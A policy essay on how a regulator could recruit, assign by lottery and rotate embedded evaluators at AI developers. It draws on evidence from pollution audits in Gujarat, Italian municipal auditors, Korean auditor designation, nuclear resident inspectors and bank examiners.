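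This approach admits people whom a stricter rule would exclude. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, worked at OpenAI until October 2024 and joined the panel twenty months later. Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research are also members, although OpenAI announced agreements with both their employers in November 2026. The prohibition on contracts applies to experts but does not expressly cover their employers. The declaration does cover financial and non-financial support for a candidate's research institution, so free computing from a developer would presumably belong on it. Making these ties public lets outsiders judge whether a member should work on a particular question.

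Experts earn fees for answering the AI Office's questions. For each task it requests, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It pays them at its usual rates, but the regulation gives no amounts. Members may also prepare an official warning about a dangerous model on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no fee for that work. This is a poor incentive to copy, because the board would particularly want to hear about dangers it had not thought to ask about. Article 69 also lets national governments call on the experts and allows charges for their help, but it left the level of those charges to the implementing regulation, which does not set it.

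The panel has little power to obtain information by itself. A rapporteur who wants documents from a provider needs the support of a third of the members, or 20 people. The AI Office then decides within two weeks of a complete request whether to ask the provider for them. A majority of members must support an official warning, and the AI Office may close it without action.

The Commission can also appoint experts from the panel, or others who meet the same conditions, to evaluate a model on its behalf. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* allows it to demand access to the model, including source code, and to fine a provider that refuses. It does not mention evaluators working at the company for months, reading staff messages or interviewing employees. The Commission would need wider powers to turn its list into a pool for embedded evaluation.

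The panel had only just begun its work by late 2026. It nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and self-improving AI. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported two days later that the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' answers about their safety and security measures, and that its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had pointed to its use of the panel's recommendations. The European Commission mentioned no official warning or model evaluation by the panel on its page of 5 November. The panel is good evidence that a public body can recruit 60 respected experts under published conflict-of-interest rules, but there is not yet any evidence on how well such experts evaluate a reluctant developer.

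### Combining the sources

A sensible pool would use different sources for different jobs. The board could employ six team leaders, one at each developer, and fill the other 30 posts with staff lent by evaluator organisations. The leaders would answer only to the board. They would decide what their teams examined and sign the findings, so a lent evaluator who feared trouble with their employer could not quietly drop a line of inquiry. Listed experts, such as virologists or chip security specialists, could join a team for a few weeks when needed, so the board would not have to find them work all year.

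Another advantage of using several organisations is their combined expertise. Brundage and colleagues point out that a single organisation may lack the range of expertise for a full audit, and that a consortium or subcontractors can fill the gaps. METR's knowledge of AI agents and SecureBio's knowledge of biology would be more useful on the same team than in separate contracts. However, people with different methods and software must learn to work together, which will take up some of the first months.

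The board should also check the organisations themselves. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an assessor have a record of finding weaknesses in AI models and strong security practices of its own. Security matters a good deal when an evaluator is lent, because a developer's secrets could leak through the computers of an organisation that the report does not name. Organisations that sell other services to developers should not be eligible to lend evaluators, because this would recreate the conflict of interest that critics saw in Anthropic's deal with Accenture.

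### Shares in developers

AEF-1 is a useful starting point for the rules on independence, but it covers the terms of a particular evaluation between a developer and an evaluator organisation. A pool raises a wider problem because the board may send the same evaluator to a rival developer a year later. Someone who owns shares in OpenAI could also profit from a harsh finding that delayed a release at Anthropic, so keeping shareholders away from the company whose shares they own is not enough.

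The simplest rule would bar evaluators, and partners who share their finances, from owning shares or options in any developer the board covers. The rule could still allow broad investment funds, because a single developer is a small part of them and almost everyone with a pension owns some. A disclosure threshold like the EU's €10,000 is less suitable for people who work inside developers, because they will learn things that could move a share price. A flat ban also avoids arguments about what a private company's shares are worth.

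Former employees of AI companies may be willing to sell their equity but unable to. Koivula and Tlaie note that some of the technical talent for assessments may come from these companies, and that such people usually have to wait before they can cash out. A ban on holding equity, with no other provision, would exclude them for as long as the developer chose to restrict sales. The developer could also influence who joins the pool by approving sales for some candidates and refusing them for others.

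A statute could solve this by making the developer buy back an accepted evaluator's shares before the first posting, at a price set by an independent valuer. The evaluator would then have a sum that no later finding could change, like the fixed pension a retired audit partner may keep while serving on the PCAOB. Putting the shares in a trust would work less well, because evaluators would still know what they owned.

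### Former and future employers

Recent employment is harder to regulate because the people with the closest ties to a developer often know best where to look for problems. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, presumably knows more about its monitoring than almost any outsider. OpenAI could reasonably object if the board sent him to evaluate it. Former employees can be biased for or against the developer, depending on how they left.

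Existing rules vary. The EU bars only current employees and contractors, while California's AB 1405 makes some former employees wait a year. Brundage and colleagues favour cooling-off periods, but suggest that people who recently left developers could serve in narrow roles instead of leading an audit. They might build a test or explain how training software usually works, while a colleague without the same ties decides what the results mean.

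The board could combine these ideas for a pool. Former employees would not join evaluations of their old company for two years. During that time they could take a narrow role in evaluating another developer if they had sold their shares, and the team leader could not have worked at any developer recently. The former employer might still worry that its secrets would leak, and the rival might worry that the evaluator was hostile, so the board would have to hear objections from both. Former employees could also brief a team about their old company without joining the team, provided the statute exempted the briefing from confidentiality agreements.

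The prospect of future jobs creates a similar conflict of interest that is easier to conceal. An evaluator who hopes to work at Google in a year may soften a report without discussing a job with anyone. The board cannot prevent such hopes, but it can forbid evaluators from discussing jobs with any developer during a posting and require them to report approaches within a few days. A cooling-off period after the posting would make a favourable report less useful for getting a job.

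The duty should fall on developers as well. American audit law takes this approach by barring an accounting firm from auditing a client if a member of the audit team moves into certain senior finance jobs there within a year. An AI board could fine a developer that recruited an evaluator too early. Withdrawing the board's evaluators would not be a sensible punishment, since the developer might welcome that.

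These restrictions need to be in the statute. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that prevent people from changing employers, and several leading developers have their headquarters there, so a clause in an evaluator's contract might be unenforceable where the board needed it. Even a valid restriction would put off some candidates because they couldn't take the best-paid jobs for a time, and the board might have to compensate them. Staff from evaluator organisations would mind less, because they have a job to return to.

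### Security clearance

Some tests involve classified information about cyberattacks or biological weapons, so the evaluators who run them will need government clearance. Thomas points out that foreign nationals cannot get the American clearances for the most sensitive of this work. If the board required clearance for every post, it could lose some of the field's most experienced people. The EU's list gives METR's Hjalmar Wijk as Swedish and Apollo's Charlotte Stix as Austrian.

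Most embedded work, such as reading a developer's incident reports or checking whether it kept a promise about testing, does not require classified information. The board could require clearance for one post in each team, or six in all, and put those evaluators in charge of the classified tests. Their colleagues would have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence, but that would be a smaller loss than excluding every foreigner. Everybody else would still need an ordinary background check to protect the developer's own secrets.

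Clearance also gives the government influence over the pool. An American president who could not dismiss the board's members might still remove an evaluator by having their clearance withdrawn. If only six posts required clearance, the president could not remove the other evaluators this way. The board should also start clearance applications well before it needs the evaluators, because checks can take many months.

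### How strict to be

Each of these rules excludes candidates from a field that is already short of people. Suppose, for illustration, that 120 people have the right skills and would accept a posting. Forty of them left a developer within the past two years. Of the other 80, twenty own shares that they cannot sell, and of the remaining 60, fifteen cannot obtain clearance. A board that excluded all three groups would have 45 candidates. To fill 36 posts and keep another nine people (a quarter as many) between postings, it would need all 45, including those whose skills did not match the vacancies. It could not dismiss anyone for poor work without falling short of that number.

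Now suppose the board limits clearance to six posts, arranges for candidates to sell their shares, and opens two narrow roles in each team to recent employees of other developers. There would be 80 candidates for the 24 remaining posts, including the six team leader posts, although only some of them could take the posts that require clearance. All 120 candidates could be considered for the twelve narrow roles. Nobody in the pool would own a stake in a developer or evaluate a company they had recently left.

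A very strict board might also get judgements that are less independent than it expected. Evaluators who have never worked on a large model may have to ask the developer which results are normal and which records are worth reading. Even with no financial interest in the answer, they would be relying on the company they were supposed to check. INPO uses working engineers from other plants to avoid much the same problem, since they know what a well-run control room looks like.

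Lax rules would do damage that is hard to see, because a report from an evaluator with a hidden interest looks just like an honest one. If the interest came out later, developers and the public would have reason to doubt that person's earlier reports too. The board should not bend the rules on shares and job talks even when it is short of people, because candidates can comply by selling or waiting. It has more room to make exceptions for past employment, which candidates cannot change and which may be why they are good at the work. It could publish each exception with its reasons, as the EU publishes its experts' declarations, and have a second evaluator check the main conclusions of anyone given an exception.

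## Assigning evaluators to developers

Once the board has a pool of evaluators, it could let each developer choose from the whole pool or from a shortlist, make the choice itself, or draw names at random. Researchers have studied what happens when regulators stop factories, local governments and listed companies from choosing their own auditors, and the evidence is better than for any other question a board would face.

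### Evidence that the choice matters

The best study is a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 factories in 2009 and 2010, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

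The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a common fund, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the agency's. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Towards the end, the agency also checked a sample of those plants, which let the researchers compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

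Auditors chosen by plants falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits. The new rules cut these false reports by 80 per cent. These auditors also reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), and the new rules reduced this understatement by 50 to 70 per cent. The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

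Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better auditors. This is encouraging for an AI board, which would have to recruit from the same organisations that developers hire now.

Gujarat's old audit system had many of the safeguards that supporters of licensed verifiers propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate that they had to renew every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and they could lose the certificate for inaccurate work. Yet plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), less than it cost to take the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely reviewed them, so the threat of losing a certificate was probably weak. A licensing scheme with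 tougher enforcement might do better.

The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, because every treated plant received the whole package. Auditors may have become more honest because plants could no longer dismiss them, because someone might check their readings, or because they now earned a fee they did not want to lose. Separating these effects would have required more groups, such as plants that were randomly assigned an auditor but still paid for the audit. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. A board that copied only the random assignment could not expect the full 80 per cent.

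Inspecting plants more often seems to be a poor substitute. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) describes another part of the trial, in which retired officials roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year at each plant. They cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers think too many steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

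### The Italian lottery

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of how auditors are chosen. Every Italian municipality must have its budget audited, by three accountants if it has more than 15,000 inhabitants and by one otherwise. Until 2012 the mayor's majority on the council chose the auditors. A law passed during the debt crisis of 2011 replaced this with a lottery. The municipality still pays the auditors, within national limits that the law did not change.

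The lottery began in each municipality when the current auditor's three-year term ran out. These terms ended at different times between 2012 and 2015, for reasons mayors could not control, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares municipalities that already had a randomly drawn auditor with those still waiting for one, using a sample of 5,603 municipalities from 2007 to 2015.

The draw broke most of the personal ties between auditors and mayors. Before it, almost a third of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, and municipalities reappointed 57 per cent of auditors for a second term. Both figures fell to about 1 per cent. Municipal budget surpluses, excluding transfers and interest, rose by 8 per cent, or €16 per inhabitant, and debt repayments rose by a similar percentage. Municipalities collected over 20 per cent more property tax without raising the rate, apparently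 by pursuing tax evaders, and they did not cut spending.

Italian mayors serve five years and auditors three, so even before the lottery some mayors inherited an auditor from their predecessor. Vannutelli found that municipalities ran larger deficits and repaid less debt in years when the current mayor had chosen the auditor. This supports the main result without relying on the timing of the reform.

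Another study of the lottery reached nearly the opposite result. Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors’ Conflict of Interest*, found that reported surpluses fell by €34 to €42 per inhabitant after the draw. They think the new auditors were exposing problems the old ones had helped to hide. In central and southern Italy, where most of the effect occurred, the first digits of the published figures also moved closer to the pattern that accountants expect in honest data. But they found no such change in the digits nationwide, and they estimated that surpluses rose among the larger municipalities.

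Vannutelli reran Barone and colleagues' analysis and attributes most of the disagreement to the comparison group. They included municipalities in five self-governing regions that set their own budget rules, and she excluded those municipalities. Her choice seems better, since those regions could have diverged from the rest of Italy for many other reasons. Still, both conclude that the lottery worked, she from healthier accounts and they from worse ones. Neither study had an independent measure of the municipalities' actual finances, comparable to the repeated readings in Gujarat.

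Reappointment almost disappeared in both studies, which makes it hard to know why the lottery worked. Auditors might have become stricter because they no longer knew the mayor, or because they no longer hoped for a second term. Vannutelli finds signs of both. The effects were larger where the drawn auditor lived at least an hour away, and also where the previous auditor had been in a first term and so could hope for reappointment. An AI board would remove both influences if it chose evaluators by lottery and the developer could not ask for anyone to return.

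### Skill, fit and fees

A simple lottery could send a virologist to inspect a developer's monitoring code. Italy reduced a similar risk in its lottery for municipal auditors by requiring more experience for larger municipalities. In municipalities with more than 15,000 inhabitants, an auditor needs ten years in the profession and at least two earlier municipal appointments. In the current summary of her paper, Vannutelli reports that the lottery's effects grew with the auditors' expertise, and suggests a possible trade-off between avoiding bias and having good information.

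Italy could be selective because about 22,000 accountants joined the list, most of whom had never audited a municipality. AI evaluators are far fewer and much less interchangeable. The Italian results therefore support drawing lots among evaluators who can do a particular job, but not among the whole pool.

In South Korea, a listed company appoints its own auditor for six consecutive years, and then a regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, appoints one for the next three, according to Ji's *Four Years of Accounting Reform*. Large unlisted companies can also fall under the rule. The system followed an accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering. It may also improve audits during the six years when the company chooses, because an auditor who expects the regulator's appointee to take over has a reason not to leave anything embarrassing in the accounts.

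The evidence on quality is mixed. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that designation was associated with better reporting, measured mainly by earnings smoothing, in which managers shift profits between years to make them look steady. But according to Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*, a Korean Accounting Association study for the financial regulator found no clear improvement in audit quality. That study assessed designation together with two other reforms of the same period, minimum audit hours and audits of internal controls, whose effects could easily have hidden a modest benefit from designation. Neither study provides evidence as strong as a randomised trial would.

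Average audit fees in Korea more than doubled within a few years of 2017, from 125 million to 283 million won, according to a survey by the listed companies' association cited in Asia Economy's *Sharp Increase in Audit Fees After Enforcement of the External Audit Act*. Some of the increase paid for extra work, as designated auditors spent more hours on the accounts than freely chosen ones, even when both were new to the company. But a company that cannot refuse its auditor also has little leverage over the fee. Gujarat avoided this problem by fixing the fee in advance, and Italy by capping it. An AI board that assigned evaluators but left them to negotiate payment with the developer, as Korea did with auditors, would risk the same problem.

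Companies also complained about having to change auditors frequently. The complaint is partly about fit, since a new auditor presumably has to learn the business before asking useful questions. *A Study on Auditor Designation System* found that in 2020 the group containing Korea's four largest accounting firms received 526 designated companies, or 34.6 per cent. The rest got smaller firms, which could suit a small company better than a large exporter.

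Lee's *93% of Companies Say "Three Major Accounting Regulations in the New External Audit Act Must Be Improved"* describes a survey in which nearly all the companies wanted changes, but only 10.5 per cent said that audit quality had declined. The researcher presented the survey at a seminar co-hosted by business associations, and companies may dislike a strict auditor as much as an unsuitable one, so their complaints are better evidence about cost than about audit quality.

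### The Franken amendment

American credit-rating agencies have much the same conflict of interest as evaluators hired by developers. When a bank bundles mortgages or other loans into securities, it chooses and pays the agency that rates them, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, call this the closest analogy to developers funding their own evaluators, and note that it undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

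In 2010 Al Franken, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, proposed that a board assign agencies to these securities. Congress included a weaker version in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the SEC had to study the idea and then set up an assignment system, unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public and investors better.

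SEC staff wrote the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), and the commissioners expressed no view on it. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff weighed three options: assigning agencies, changing an existing programme meant to encourage ratings by agencies that the issuer had not hired, and paying agencies in a way that rewarded accuracy. They did not choose one, but recommended a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss the study. The SEC held the roundtable on 14 May 2013 and never adopted the assignment system.

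This history does not show that assignment would have failed. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) describes staff who wanted more research before deciding. The law allowed the SEC to prefer an alternative and left much to its judgement, so it could keep the old system by not deciding. The rating agencies could also make their case privately. The SEC's *Comments on Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study* records staff meetings with Moody's and Fitch, two of the dominant agencies, but also with Franken and smaller agencies that might have gained business from assignment. The meetings are therefore weak evidence that lobbying stopped the plan.

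A legislature that wants an AI board to assign evaluators should put that requirement and a starting date in the statute. The statute could also require a simple random draw among qualified evaluators if the board has not adopted its own procedure by that date, so that a delay would not let developers keep choosing their own evaluators.

Even when an assignment system works, the organizations it covers can later regain some control over who evaluates them. Vannutelli reports that in December 2019, Italy's large municipalities negotiated with the national government and won back the power to choose the head of their audit committee. An AI developer might ask for a similar concession, such as choosing only the team leader. This would restore much of the developer's influence because, under the staffing plan described earlier, the leader decides what the team examines and signs its findings.

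### A draw for AI evaluators

A board could choose each team using what it knows about individual evaluators, such as who is good at getting answers from evasive managers. But developers would have a reason to lobby the board over every appointment, and a government that controlled the board could send lenient evaluators to a favoured company. Random selection makes such pressure much less useful. The best compromise is for the board to decide which skills each post requires and then choose at random from the evaluators who have them.

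Suppose developers A, B and C each need one person to test models and another to check company practices. The pool has four testers, T1 to T4, and four practice specialists, P1 to P4. T1's wife works at A. P1's employer is negotiating a contract with B. Under the eligibility rules, the board bars T1 from A and P1 from B, but it can still assign each of them to either of the other two developers.

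If the board fills the posts one at a time, drawing for C and then B, it may be left with only T1 and T4 for A, and T4 then gets the post without a real draw. It is better to treat every complete set of postings as a single lottery ticket. There are 24 ways to place three of the four testers at three developers. Six of them put T1 at A and are not permitted, which leaves 18. The specialists also have 18 permitted arrangements, so there are 18 × 18 = 324 tickets, and the board draws one. The table gives each person's chance of each result.

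| Evaluator | Barred from | Sent to A | Sent to B | Sent to C | In reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | A | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| T2, T3 and T4, each | — | 33% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| P1 | B | 33% | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| P2, P3 and P4, each | — | 22% | 33% | 22% | 22% |

A board with 36 posts to fill would have too many possible sets of postings to list, but a computer could draw sets at random and discard those that broke a rule. If each evaluator were barred from one of the six developers, roughly one set in 700 would satisfy that rule, so the search would take almost no time.

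Whoever writes the list of skills could still rig the draw. If the post at A required experience with one unusual testing program, and only T3 had used it, T3 would be certain to get the post. The board should therefore publish the required skills before matching them to names, and explain any post for which fewer than three people qualify. It should also hold the draw in public. Italian prefectures, the local offices of the interior ministry, do this with a computer. In Sicily the city council runs the draw, and Vannutelli warns that this raises the risk of abuse.

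Evaluators can honestly differ in strictness even when they are assigned at random. If T2 is stricter than T3, the developer assigned T2 may have to delay a release while a rival goes ahead. This should even out over several rounds, but one unlucky assignment could still delay a company by three months. Larger teams and repeat tests by different evaluators would reduce the difference. Evaluators also differ in strictness when developers choose their own, but then every developer can choose the more lenient T3.

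The evidence from Gujarat also applies less well to AI safety evaluation. Dust from a chimney can be measured, so a second reading can show that an auditor lied, whereas two competent, honest evaluators can disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Assigning evaluators at random should still remove the incentive to please the developer, but the board may find it much harder to measure the improvement.

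### Limits on objections

Suppose the draw sends evaluators T3 and P1 to developer A, T1 and P4 to B, and T2 and P2 to C, with T4 and P3 in reserve. A discovers that P1 interviewed for a job at C last month, and objects. The board should uphold the objection and send P3 instead. B objects to T1 because T1 has published harsh criticism of B's models. The board should reject this objection, because otherwise developers could exclude any evaluator who had found a problem with their models.

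If developers could object as often as they liked without giving a reason, they would soon be choosing their evaluators again. A has three eligible testers. Suppose it prefers T4, and the board replaces a rejected tester by drawing from the other eligible ones. A's chance of getting T4 is one in three with no objections, two in three with one free objection, and certain with two. Even one free objection is enough for A to be sure of avoiding the tester it fears most.

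A shortlist is also weakest against the most important problem, which is a developer avoiding a particularly strict evaluator. In the Italian region of Friuli-Venezia Giulia, a municipality can choose among three drawn candidates for each post. If a developer could choose among three people drawn at random from eight equally qualified evaluators, it would have a three in eight chance of getting its favourite and would never have to accept its least favourite. A shortlist is still better than letting the developer choose freely from the whole pool.

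The board should accept only objections that are based on a listed ground and come with evidence. Suitable grounds include a financial interest, a close personal tie, a failed security check, job talks with a rival, and the lack of a skill required for the post. The board should not limit the number of objections about genuine conflicts of interest, since ignoring a fourth conflict would be as bad as ignoring the first. Objections about skill are easier to invent, so the board could allow each developer only one per round.

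Time limits also matter, because without them a developer could lose every objection and still keep evaluators away from a six-week training run. The developer might have five working days to object, and the board five more to decide. If the board missed its deadline, the evaluator would start work unless the objection concerned security.

A developer might also create a conflict of interest after seeing which evaluator was drawn. It could offer the evaluator a job, or sue the evaluator's employer, and then argue that the evaluator was no longer impartial. The board should disregard a conflict that the developer created after the draw, unless the evaluator encouraged it. If the evaluator accepted the job, the board would have to draw a replacement, but it could deny the developer any further objection on grounds of skill.

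Evaluators could also undermine the draw by refusing difficult companies. About 20 per cent of the Italian auditors drawn first turned down the job, most often because the municipality was far away. If the evaluators in the example refused at that rate, one reserve for each skill would not be enough in about one round in five. Italian auditors have other clients, whereas the board would pay members of its pool to be available. It could make accepting a posting a condition of membership and excuse people only for reasons such as illness, family duties or a conflict of interest.

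## Rotating evaluators between developers

An evaluator whom the board has chosen by lot starts with no reason to please the developer. But after a year or two, the evaluator has friends at the company, may hope for a job there, and has approved work that would be embarrassing to criticise later. Rotation moves evaluators on before these ties grow too strong. Developers also gain little from winning over an evaluator who will soon leave, especially if a new evaluator will then read the same records.

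Evaluators who rotate between developers can also compare them. If a manager claims that a safeguard is impractical, an evaluator who saw a rival use it every day will know that it can be done.

However, each time an evaluator rotates out, the replacement has to get to know the developer's code and staff from scratch. Rotation also brings people who know one developer's secrets into a competitor's offices.

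### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors full-time at nuclear plants in 1978. These "resident inspectors" do a job much like that of embedded evaluators. They watch operators at work, check the plant's own accounts of events, and are usually the first officials to respond when something goes wrong. They live nearby, so the NRC (2022) discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees.

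The NRC has changed its limit on how long they may stay at one plant five times.

| From | Maximum stay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The programme's early years | 3 years | Protecting inspectors' objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover; the NRC had found no problem with objectivity |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Fear of losing experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at each plant |
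| 1998 | 7 years | Budget |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

*Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) recounts the early changes. The NRC (1998) attributed the seven-year limit to "the realities of the budget situation". *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the decision to allow ten years. Hanson (2025), one of the commissioners who voted for it, explained in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that making inspectors move house every seven years had made the posts hard to fill.

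Money and staffing drove most of these changes, so the limits do not show how long an inspector can stay before becoming too friendly with the plant. *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, a 1983 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, said that the NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem, though the NRC's ways of testing for it were limited. Canada had kept two resident inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without making them move, and had identified no case of lost objectivity. Both findings are weaker than they look, because inspectors who lose objectivity mostly show it by not reporting problems.

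The GAO has better evidence on lost knowledge. It interviewed 21 resident inspectors, who generally said they had needed one to two years to feel comfortable at their plant. Some added that after a couple of years, the isolated faults they had noted early began to form patterns, which led them to deeper problems. Forced moves also drove people away. When the NRC began reassigning regional inspectors to plants, 17 per cent of its reactor operations inspectors left within a year, compared with 3.5 per cent the year before.

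Most inspectors did not stay long enough for the limit to matter. Callan found that in November 1997 junior residents had been at their current plant for an average of 1.36 years and senior residents for 2.13 years. If they had all served full five-year tours, with arrivals spread evenly, the average would have been about two and a half years. In the 1997 fiscal year, 22.3 per cent of residents left the programme, twice the rate of three years earlier. Many plants must have had an inspector still learning the job, which no maximum could have prevented. An AI board should therefore work as hard to keep evaluators until the end of a posting as to make them leave when it is over.

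The NRC's current manual, issued in June 2026, also sets a minimum stay. Residents should not normally move in their first four years. They may return to a plant only after at least four years in other assignments. The region may send a successor up to twelve months before the incumbent leaves. At sites that process nuclear fuel, the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) sets a typical overlap of about three months and requires residents to spend at least a week each year inspecting elsewhere.

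A rotation limit can have loopholes. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated a complaint about an inspector who had served at one plant, worked for several years on matters involving its owner, and then became the resident inspector at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. It found no breach of policy, but it did find that one set of guidance capped a tour at seven years while another, revised in 2024, let managers approve repeated tours at the same plant without a break. An AI board could avoid such loopholes by counting an evaluator's total time at a developer, including work there on behalf of an evaluator organisation.

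Nuclear inspectors have to move home when they rotate to another plant. AI evaluators should have to move less often, because several leading developers have offices in the same part of California. Secrecy is the harder problem for AI, and it barely comes up in the NRC's debates about tour length.

### Bank examiners

American regulators also keep examiners inside the largest banks. In 2013 a team of foreign regulators reviewed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. According to American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks*, the team recommended moving on-site examiners to a central office, particularly those who had spent more than five years at one bank. The OCC had been criticised for missing large trading losses at JPMorgan, known as the "London Whale" affair. Federal Financial Analytics' *OCC to Rotate On-Site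 Examiners at Biggest U.S. Banks* reports that the OCC responded in 2014 with a five-year rotation schedule and moved some examiners into a group that looked for risks across the industry.

The review (OCC, 2013) also proposed that specialists work on several banks for shorter periods. This would relieve shortages of rare skills and make banks easier to compare. An AI board could use its listed experts in the same way.

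The person who makes decisions about a developer may work off site. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, rotates the examiners in charge at large banks but not the case managers who supervise those banks, often remotely. The OCC and the Federal Reserve rotate comparable staff every five years, as American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports. The GAO, quoted by Banking Dive, warned that case managers who stay with one bank for a long time "risk developing close relationships with institution management". An AI board would have similar staff at its headquarters, who would handle developers' objections and read drafts by the board's evaluators. These staff should rotate too, but could do so less often because they would see fewer secrets.

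Rotation is also easy to count, so a board may rely on it in place of harder checks. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) criticised the OCC for judging its risk of capture (serving the industry's interests over the public's) by only two indicators, the tone of its press coverage and how much its examiners rotated. The OCC did not analyse how many staff moved to or from the banks. An AI board that relied on the same indicators could meet its rotation targets every year while many of its evaluators left for jobs at developers.

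Under federal law, a senior bank examiner may not take paid work at a bank for a year after leaving the regulator if they were responsible for that bank during at least two of their last twelve months in the job. This rule suits an examiner who stays at one bank until resigning, but it works less well with rotation, because someone who spent the final year at a second bank could join the first immediately. The law also lets examiners join a rival of the bank they oversaw. An AI statute should start the one-year ban at the end of each posting and apply it to every developer in the scheme.

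The GAO bases its recommendation to rotate examiners on economic theory about collusion, academic work on regulatory capture and the government's standards for internal controls. The reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't measure how much more a newly arrived examiner finds.

### Audit partners and audit firms

Auditing offers better measurements, partly because researchers can study thousands of published accounts. American law requires the lead and reviewing partners on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, but the audit firm can stay indefinitely. The European Union generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, although member states can allow up to 20 if the company puts the work out to tender, or 24 if it has joint auditors.

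The two kinds of rotation seem to have different effects in the short term. Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied mandatory partner rotation in China in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014). They found that auditors required more corrections to the accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. Departing partners apparently become more careful because they expect a successor to review their files, and the successor then finds further errors.

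Italy required listed companies to change audit firms long before the EU did. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of audited earnings there was lower in the first three years after a change than later in the new firm's tenure, even though the new auditors worked extra hours at the start.

The studies used different measures in different countries, so the contrast is only suggestive. An obvious explanation is that a new partner inherits the firm's files and colleagues who know the client, while a new firm has to start almost from nothing. This favours replacing evaluators one at a time over replacing a whole team, and would be a reason not to assign each developer to a single evaluator organisation.

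Rotation does little if the company chooses the next auditor. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors from filing false reports for the factories that hired them.

### How long a posting should last

Rotating evaluators between AI developers wastes less technical knowledge than rotating inspectors between nuclear plants. A plant changes slowly, so an inspector who has learned it can use that knowledge for years. An AI developer may rewrite its monitoring software within months, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. An evaluator who stayed for five years would have to relearn much of the code anyway.

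Other knowledge lasts longer, such as which engineers give straight answers, what managers promised after the last incident, and where the company keeps records that nobody mentions. The residents who saw isolated faults turn into patterns had this kind of knowledge. An evaluator probably can't learn much of it in a four-month visit like Apollo's at OpenAI.

Nobody has measured how long an outsider takes to learn a developer's private codebase. If it takes six months, and the evaluator is half as useful on average during that time, each posting loses the equivalent of three months' work. That is half of a six-month posting, a sixth of an 18-month posting and a twelfth of a three-year one.

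Posting length also determines how many evaluators the board needs. Let T be the length of a posting in months and C the months an evaluator must then spend away from all developers. One full cycle lasts T + C months, of which the evaluator spends T in a post. On average, a pool of N people therefore fills N × T / (T + C) posts. Turning this round gives

pool = posts × (T + C) / T.

If evaluators spend six months away between 18-month postings, the board needs 36 × 24 / 18 = 48 evaluators to fill 36 posts. If they spend twelve months away, it needs 36 × 30 / 18 = 60. The table shows the same calculation for other lengths, with six months of learning in every case.

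| Posting length | Fully effective posts, out of 36 | Pool with 6 months away | Pool with 12 months away | New evaluators at each developer per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 | 72 | 108 | 12 |
| 12 months | 27 | 54 | 72 | 6 |
| 18 months | 30 | 48 | 60 | 4 |
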